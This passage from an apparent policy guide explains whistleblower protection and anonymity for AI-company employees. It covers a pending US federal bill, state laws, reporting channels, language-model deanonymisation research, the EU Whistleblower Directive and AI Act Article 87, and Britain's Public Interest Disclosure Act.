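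Employers have stronger grounds to object to the bill's breadth. Its first category covers any violation of federal law related to the use of AI, which could include a small shop's failure to pay overtime correctly because its scheduling software miscalculated the hours. "Substantial and specific danger" is also open to interpretation, although courts have interpreted the phrase for decades in cases about government employees.

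Another likely objection is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could report a danger first, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to justify firing her. But she would still have to show that she reasonably believed her report and that it contributed to the decision to fire her. A company that had recorded her poor work before she reported anything would already have much of the evidence it needed. The heavier burden would mainly hurt companies that fire people without keeping records or explaining why, and would give them a good reason to put their explanations in writing.

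### The bill's prospects

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress went into recess, but failed. Any one senator can block a bill under this procedure, as one did with the data centre measure described in CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. Supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence bill or another bill that Congress has to pass. If it is not law when this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

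Another federal proposal could affect AI whistleblowers by replacing state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo two outside audits a year. For three years, it would also block state laws on how companies develop AI models.

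The two lawmakers later divided the draft into 11 bills and moved its safety rules to the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The effect on employees would depend largely on whether Congress replaced SB 53's protections for them as well as its duties for companies. If Congress removed those protections without passing the whistleblower bill, a safety researcher in California could lose protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, but it would not cover that report.

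The federal duties would also help employees. A company that hid an incident from a federal regulator would be breaking federal law, so its staff could report a violation without having to argue that there was a danger. Obernolte co-sponsors the whistleblower bill too, and the two measures would work better together than alone.

The new Congress may change the terms of the deal. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. Grassley and Hawley, both Republicans, have already sponsored the whistleblower bill. If they and every Democrat supported a new version, it would still need at least two more Republicans. President Trump would then have to sign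 it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

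## How far anonymity protects a whistleblower

While the federal bill is pending, companies can lawfully fire many AI employees for reporting a danger. Some will prefer to remain anonymous, as four then-current OpenAI employees did when they signed the 2024 open letter.

The recipient of a confidential report knows the whistleblower's name and withholds it, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know it. The difference matters most when somebody with legal power asks for the name, because a court can order an official or a journalist to reveal it only if they know it. Neither kind helps much if the employer can work out from the report's contents who wrote it.

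### Who learns the name

| Channel | Who learns the name | How it could come out |
|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Compliance or legal staff, or an outside operator, unless the employee withholds it | The company can look for the reporter itself, and a regulator or court can demand the file |
| SB 53's internal process | Nobody, if the process is truly anonymous | Technical records, or details in the report |
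| SEC, through a lawyer | The lawyer, and the SEC before it pays a reward | A court order to the lawyer, or a case in which the defendant is entitled to the name |
| New York attorney general's portal | The office, if the employee gives her name | A lawsuit or a public records request |
| Congress | The staff of the member or committee | Mostly the office's own decision |
| Journalist | Usually the reporter, sometimes an editor | A subpoena, subject to state shield laws |
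| Support group | Its staff, if the employee gives her name | A subpoena, unless legal privilege applies |

#### Inside the company

Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to let staff raise accounting and auditing concerns anonymously, but it has no such requirement for safety concerns. Transformer notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also represent the company in a dispute with the employee. Regulators can also demand records of internal reports, as the FTC did in its 2025 chatbot study.

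SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation, so it needs a way to write back to someone it can't identify. It must also share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Employers must give staff clear notice of their rights, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

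The law doesn't say who should run the process. A form run by an outside operator would be safer than one on the company's own network, where server records might identify the sender. The process is also open only to covered employees, who may be only a few people on the safety team.

In July 2025, five of six leading AI companies had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI companies*, a post by people campaigning for them to do so. OpenAI was the exception. AIWI says the company published its policy after revelations about its exit agreements. Transformer found that the policy was general and offered few specific protections. Anthropic later published a narrower policy.

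Publishing a whistleblowing policy helps protect anonymity, because employees can read it without asking anyone for it. One insider told the campaigners that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, according to the same post. These quotes show why some people avoid internal channels, but they are not evidence of how common this is.

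The survey evidence is thin. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered accuracy and capability as well as safety, so the 82% includes people who stayed silent about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" may also include many people outside the frontier companies.

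No published survey with a documented sample appears to have measured trust in internal channels at those companies. AIWI and Coventry University are surveying employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report.

#### Government bodies

An employee can report to the SEC anonymously and still qualify for a reward if a lawyer files for her. The lawyer checks her identity and keeps a signed copy of the form, and the SEC doesn't learn her name until it is about to pay her. The agency must then keep her name confidential, though it can share the name with other authorities and may have to give it to a defendant in a public case. Attorney-client privilege protects what she told the lawyer, but courts often hold that it doesn't cover a client's name on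 its own. They make exceptions when the name would reveal the substance of the advice, and this might well apply to someone who hired the lawyer only to file an anonymous report.

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct, as Gurrieri (2026) reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* says they can submit "confidential" complaints through a secure online portal. The whistleblower portal that her office launched in 2019 goes further and accepts anonymous reports. Users connect through Tor, a browser that hides their internet address, and identify themselves by a code, according to FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"*. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) adds that the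 office can ask them questions without learning who they are. If AI workers use the same system, as seems likely, the office would never need to know their names. The EU's AI Office also has an anonymous reporting tool.

According to a separate Mondaq briefing, James's office says it can act on tips under New York's data security law and the federal computer-hacking statute. In November she created a unit that will also enforce the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). If the unit sued a company, the company might ask the court for the whistleblower's name. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court recognised the federal government's privilege to withhold an informant's identity, but held that the privilege gives way when a fair trial requires the name.

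Public records requests are a smaller risk. The news outlet Straight Arrow used New York's Freedom of Information Law to obtain submissions to another of James's portals, which takes complaints about immigration officers. Its article, *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*, quotes one submission and the name its author gave. Officials can withhold records whose release would invade someone's privacy or interfere with an investigation, so a serious tip about an AI company should be safer.

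Federal public records law does not apply to Congress, and the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause makes it hard for a court to force members or their aides to reveal what they learned in legislative work. But the clause also protects a member who reads out the whistleblower's name at a hearing, so the whistleblower depends heavily on the discretion of the office she approaches.

#### Journalists and support groups

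Reporters usually know who their sources are. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, which makes the story harder to trace to any one of them. Some newsrooms also accept tips from people whose names they never learn. DarkOwl's *Whistleblower Sites 101* reports that more than 60 news organisations use SecureDrop, a submission system that runs on Tor.

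In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse journalists from testifying about their sources to a grand jury. California and New York have strong shield laws that let journalists refuse to name a source, but these laws do not bind a federal grand jury.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) accepts messages by encrypted email, the Signal app and a form on Tor. Whistleblower Aid, which takes whistleblowers as clients, uses SecureDrop for first contact. Its *SecureDrop* page warns that the system cannot protect someone who is already under surveillance or whose computer is compromised. Attorney-client privilege probably covers a request to Whistleblower Aid's lawyers for legal advice, even if they turn the case down. It would not normally cover a conversation with a support group's non-lawyer staff, whom a company could subpoena.

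Small mistakes can undo these precautions. AIWI suggests that people who want to book an interview under an alias add "+survey" to their Gmail username, but this leaves the original address visible. Apple's option generates a random forwarding address, which hides the original from the recipient.

### Why small teams defeat anonymity

In a hypothetical case, a newspaper quotes an internal document that twelve people had seen, three of whom had objected to it in a meeting. Their manager suspects those three before any investigation begins. If the source is one of the twelve, and an objector is ten times as likely as a non-objector to have contacted the paper, each of the three has about a 26% chance of being the source, compared with less than 3% for each of the other nine.

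Suppose the company then checks its records and finds that only five people, one objector and four others, had opened the version the newspaper quoted. The chance that this objector is the source rises to 71%, although the newspaper has kept its promise and nobody has broken any encryption. If 300 people had seen the document and 75 had objected, each objector's chance would have started at about 1%.

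The company could easily punish the wrong person, since there is a 29% chance that its suspect is not the whistleblower. California's section 1102.5 forbids retaliation even against someone the employer only believes has reported a violation, so an employee who reported nothing could have a claim.

Employees may become suspected whistleblowers long before they decide to report. After the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, AI workers at several companies discussed his warnings in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Employers can usually read the office channels. New York's rule that workers should normally tell their employer first creates a similar problem, because a worker who does so and then files an anonymous report has already revealed her concerns.

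### Records, devices and court orders

Company systems often record who opened, copied or printed a file, and when. A company can also give each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace a quoted sentence to one reader's copy.

Employers can generally inspect the devices and networks they provide, which is why AIWI tells people to take its survey on a personal device and a private network. A personal phone offers more protection, but not always enough. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers the company later fired to unlock their personal phones. An employee may refuse, but an at-will employer can usually dismiss her for refusing.

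A company that can't identify a source can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the website or email provider the source used. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required a company executive to show evidence for her libel claim before she could unmask an anonymous critic. A company may find it easier to produce such evidence when it is suing over stolen secrets than when it only objects to criticism.

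In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to news websites. A California appeals court blocked its subpoenas, partly because the Stored Communications Act bars email providers from giving message contents to private litigants. The Act's bar does not cover account names and login records.

### Identifying authors with language models

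An anonymous report also reveals how its author writes and what she knows. Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text. *AIDBench* (2024) distinguishes closed-set attribution, in which the author is known to be on a list of suspects, from open-set attribution, in which she may not be on the list.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. One of the researchers, who had been a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, ran the test on 15,136 anonymous reviews whose authorship had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, for 5%.

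The results depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but none by people it rated as unknown. The reviewers were mostly AI researchers, which suggests a serious risk for safety staff with long publication records. An engineer who has published little is much harder to identify this way.

Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. Having another model paraphrase the text helped protect anonymity, but not reliably. Paraphrasing cut two models' accuracy from about 41% to 15% on a separate set of 398 private reviews, but it cut Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments only from 17% to 10%.

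The facts in an author's writing can identify her even when her style does not. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, then gave the profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they had made little effort to hide, and the researchers warn that most pseudonymous users would be harder to find.

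Interviews with scientists about their work more closely resemble a whistleblower's memo. Anthropic released a collection of such interviews with identifying details removed, and Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 of them to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 interviews from the same collection and judged that their agent had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. They had to check the matches by hand, so these figures are less certain than those for Hacker News.

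A smaller pool of candidates makes a correct match more likely, as Lermen and colleagues point out, so an employer comparing a memo with the emails of twelve known colleagues has an easier task than someone searching a larger pool. The match still isn't trustworthy, because software that must choose among the twelve will pick one even if someone else wrote the memo.

### Asking a chatbot for advice

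An employee might ask a chatbot whether the law protects her, or have it edit a draft of her report. If her employer runs the chatbot, the company will have a record of her plans, even if she uses a personal account and the company's privacy rules restrict who may look at that record. The company might be able to find her account by searching for a phrase from the report, much as OpenAI apparently found a user's account for the Homeland Security warrant.

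Colleagues could also find the conversation without looking for her, because a draft about a model helping with a biological weapon might trigger the company's misuse classifiers.

If a whistleblower uses a competitor's chatbot, her employer won't have the log at first. But if the employer sues her, it can demand her chats in discovery, and after *Heppner* she would struggle to claim that they were privileged. If she deletes them once she expects a lawsuit, she could be penalized for destroying evidence.

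Some services pass prompts to an AI company without the user's name or internet address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could still identify users by comparing their anonymous chats with earlier ones it held under their names. The researchers correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 users of coding agents, at a setting that also wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier chats on file. Among 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot, the success rate was at most about 10%. Rewriting the prompts to disguise who wrote them made little difference.

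Staff at an AI company probably resemble the coding group more closely, because many of them write technical prompts about the same projects for months. An employee is safer asking a lawyer about her rights than asking any chatbot.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymous reports are harder to verify. An official who receives an unsigned claim that a company skipped its safety tests can't confirm that the sender works there. Open portals also attract nonsense. Straight Arrow obtained submissions from one month of the immigration portal. Most were irrelevant, and many contained racist abuse.

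Checking that people are genuine tends to erode their anonymity. On its survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to help filter out impostors. AIWI also asks questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer. This method is better because it tests people's knowledge without recording their behavior.

The details that make a report useful to investigators can also identify the whistleblower. If a memo gives the date of a failed test and the name of the folder holding the results, an investigator knows exactly what to demand, but perhaps only four people know both facts. Filing through a lawyer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The lawyer can confirm that the client works where she says she does and pass on follow-up questions, so the first report can leave out details that would identify her.

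Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because the employee normally has to prove that the employer knew or suspected she made the report. If she hid her identity well, the company can truthfully say it did not know. She would then need evidence that it suspected her, such as questions from the security team or a sudden search of her files.

Once such an investigation starts, she may be better off having a lawyer tell the company in writing that she made the report. That ends her anonymity, but it also proves what the company knew and when, and the company will find it harder to explain any later punishment as a coincidence.

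## Whistleblower law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The leading American AI companies also employ people in Dublin, Paris and London, where different laws protect staff who report a danger. The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and relies instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998.

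A directive sets out what member states' national laws must achieve. An engineer in Dublin would therefore sue under the Irish statute, which should give her at least the protection the Directive requires.

### What the Directive requires

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, unpaid trainees, subcontractors' staff, former staff and job applicants. It also protects people who help the whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation at work. A freelance tester in Dublin would have the same rights as the company's own engineers, while one in California has little protection.

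The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. The Directive covers listed fields of EU law, such as product safety, consumer protection, data protection and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. She can also report a breach that is "very likely to occur", so she doesn't have to wait for harm.

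Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Whistleblowers can instead report directly to a national authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a whistleblower can go public if the authority she reported to takes no appropriate action within the Directive's deadline. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive, written for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, suggests that an unanswered internal report is enough. The Directive's text is stricter and requires a report to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first. Someone who wrote to an authority on 1 September 2026 and heard nothing could normally speak to a newspaper from early December, or from March 2027 if the authority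 had good reason to take longer.

A whistleblower can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

Whoever receives a report must keep the whistleblower's name secret, along with any details that could reveal it. They may disclose her identity without her consent only if the law requires it for an investigation or court case, and they must normally warn her first and explain why in writing. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but an anonymous whistleblower who is later identified has the same protection against retaliation as any other whistleblower.

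The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements and compulsory arbitration. If a whistleblower reasonably believes that she has to disclose something to reveal a breach, she isn't liable for breach of secrecy, for disclosing trade secrets or for breaking data protection rules. This could help a researcher whose evidence includes users' chats, whereas American trade-secret immunity is no defence to privacy claims. A whistleblower is still liable for any separate crime she commits to get the evidence, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

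### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, and took effect on 2 August 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the article's wording. The amendments postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, so employees have little basis for reporting breaches of those duties until then.

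Article 55 of the AI Act is the most useful provision for staff at frontier developers. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to protect the models against theft. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Many dangers that break no American law could breach this article, so a European employee may not need a separate law protecting reports of danger where no law is broken.

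Some dangers still fall outside:

- The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.
- It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether an employee could report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.
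- A high-risk system can comply with every rule and still endanger people.

In the last case, Article 82 lets a national authority order the company to remove the danger. But an employee who told the authority about the danger would not have reported an infringement, so Article 87 might not protect her. She could argue that a dangerous system defeats the Act's purpose, which includes a high level of protection for health and safety. The company would reply that this part of the Directive is aimed at loopholes, and that it followed the rules without exploiting any.

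Suppose a safety researcher in Paris finds that an unreleased model gives useful help with a biological weapon. If the company plans to release it in Europe next week without fixing the problem, she can report a likely breach of Article 55. If the company plans only to use the model internally, she may have nothing to report under the Act.

#### Differences between countries

All member states had adopted laws under the Directive by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch note that a 2024 review by the European Commission found several deficient, including in what people could report and how well the laws protected them. At that time, Ireland had not yet named an official recipient for reports about AI, although several of the largest AI companies have their European headquarters there. Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes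 the Federal Network Agency the main authority for AI systems and the central office for complaints. The agency can't enforce the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, because the AI Act gives that power only to the Commission.

A country might also fail to add the AI Act to the list of laws in its whistleblower statute. EU directives generally don't bind private employers directly, so a company could argue that the statute doesn't cover the employee's report. She could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which does bind companies directly. That is a good argument, and national judges must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can, but she might have to go through a long court case to win.

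### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. People professionally connected to the provider of such a model, or of an AI system that the office supervises, can submit reports and documents in any EU language. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous while using a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer the office's questions.

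According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the EU AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it has the power to handle the case. It aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the office on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source, but it acknowledges that it can't verify how well the protections work in practice. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or whether any led to an investigation.

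An employee could easily pick the wrong form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* also accepts allegations of infringements. That tool requires the sender's name and contact details.

The office, as quoted by AIWI, invites information about possible breaches and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Article 87 protects a narrower range of reports, so an employer could lawfully fire an employee for sending information that the office invited.

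In July 2025, Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to have the strongest protection. This has been less of a concern since August 2026, because the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities.

### A report from California

Suppose a security engineer in San Francisco discovers that her company has poorly protected the weights of a model it sells in Europe. The AI Act applies to the company, wherever its offices are, because it supplies the European market. She can send her evidence to the AI Office, which can keep her name confidential, demand the company's records and seek a fine if it finds a breach.

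The AI Office can't stop a company from firing a whistleblower whose contract is under Californian law. AIWI says EU protection against retaliation depends on whether EU law governs the person's contract. Koivula and Koch think the protection would cover both an American working in Dublin on an American contract and somebody working in San Francisco on an Irish one. Even if she is covered, a whistleblower outside Europe might need a European court to accept her case and an American court to enforce the judgment.

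Reporting to Brussels could even leave her worse off than reporting at home. California's general whistleblower statute doesn't cover breaches of European law, and federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover reports to foreign officials, so her employer could sue her over any trade secrets she disclosed.

AIWI points out that she may qualify for the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if the company misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to that agency separately. She might also report to California's attorney general if the company had made false statements about its security. If the company then fired her, it could say the reason was her report to Brussels, which no American law clearly protects. She would have to show that her American report contributed too. She would be wise to see a lawyer before reporting anywhere, and to leave trade secrets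 out of anything she sends to Europe.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers by adding a set of rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of these things:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
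- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added with effect from April 2026
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

The health and safety category requires no breach of law and no minimum number of victims. It would cover a product designer in London who warns that a chatbot is making suicidal users worse, but a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence might have no protection.

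It is less clear how the category applies to an unlikely catastrophe. The danger must exist already or be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% can't meet that standard for the disaster itself. But the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, not hurt. Somebody who leaves a loaded gun in a playground has endangered the children even if the gun probably won't go off. On this reading, which fits the wording better, a 5% chance of mass deaths is easily enough, but no reported case seems to have applied this reading to AI.

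The conditions become stricter the further the information travels:

| Recipient | What the worker must show beyond the basic test |
|---|---|
| Her employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer, for advice | Nothing more |
| A prescribed person | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within that body's remit |
| Anyone else, such as a journalist | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and is behaving reasonably. She must also normally have raised it already, or fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, unless the failure is exceptionally serious |

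A prescribed person is an official recipient of whistleblowers' reports, named on a government list. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator to include, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, does not appear to be on the list either. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about dangers arising from people's work. In offices, however, the local council usually enforces health and safety law. If the list is read literally, the prescribed person for a Google DeepMind researcher with evidence about biological weapons could be Camden Council, which covers the company's offices at King's Cross.

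A member of Parliament would usually be a better choice. MPs are prescribed persons for every subject on the list, so a worker doesn't have to figure out which regulator covers a new kind of danger. An MP can raise the matter with ministers but can't order a company to do anything.

#### Reform proposals

Campaigners and some parliamentarians, including the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer, want an independent Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards for handling reports and protect whistleblowers. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, wants the law to cover excluded groups, such as most job applicants and the genuinely self-employed, and to require employers to investigate the reports they receive. A bill from the Conservative peer Chris Holmes proposed an AI authority, which would be an obvious candidate for the list of prescribed persons. None of these proposals has become law.

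An AI authority would probably help AI staff most. The Act already covers dangerous but lawful conduct, and staff mainly lack a recipient with the expertise to understand a report and the power to act on it.

### Staff at Google DeepMind in London

British law is the main protection for Google DeepMind's staff in London. EU rules against retaliation don't cover an ordinary British employment contract, though they would protect staff in the Paris office.

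Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, even after she leaves. The two researchers who revealed their lifetime ban on criticising Google were therefore only partly bound by it. A former researcher could tell an MP about a danger to public health despite the ban. The section would not protect her if she simply argued in an interview that Google was releasing models too quickly, so the promise not to enforce the ban still matters.

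London staff can also report breaches of the AI Act. British law covers failures to comply with a legal obligation, including one under foreign law, and Google has to follow the AI Act because it offers its models in the EU. If a researcher tells her manager about a breach, she is protected without further conditions. If she tells the AI Office, she has to meet the strict test for "anyone else", because the office isn't on Britain's list. She would be safer if she first raised the problem internally or had a lawyer check her report.

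A dismissed employee who wants to keep her salary until the hearing must apply to an employment tribunal within seven days of losing her job. The tribunal will grant this only if her claim looks likely to succeed. Compensation in whistleblowing cases has no cap, which could matter to researchers who lose valuable shares.

### How both systems compare with American law

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
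|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Protected under some laws, such as New York's | Mostly unprotected, although the AI Act makes more dangers unlawful | Protected if it endangers anyone's health or safety |
| Burden of proof | Under the strongest laws, the employee shows that her report contributed, and the employer must then prove that it would have done the same anyway | The court presumes retaliation, and the employer must justify its action | The employer must show its reason, with an important exception for newer staff |
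| Anonymity | Depends on the channel | Strict duty to protect the name; countries differ on anonymous reports | No general duty to protect the name or accept anonymous reports |

The engineer in the earlier example reported a false safety claim, copied test files to her own laptop and lost her job. In the EU, she would need to prove only that she made the report and that the company fired her. The company could argue that it fired her for copying the files, but that argument would be weaker if the files were evidence for her report, because the Directive protects people who gather such evidence.

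In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower wins her claim only if her report was the main reason for the dismissal. If the tribunal thinks another reason mattered more, she loses, though she might win under an American contributing-factor test. An employee with less than two years' service must also normally prove the reason herself. That period is due to fall to six months in January 2027. For punishments short of dismissal, such as a blocked promotion, she needs to show only that the report had more than a trivial influence.

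The European presumption could also help people who report anonymously. Unlike most American laws, the Directive doesn't expressly require them to prove that the employer knew about the report. But an employer with convincing evidence that it didn't know who wrote the report would have a strong defence.
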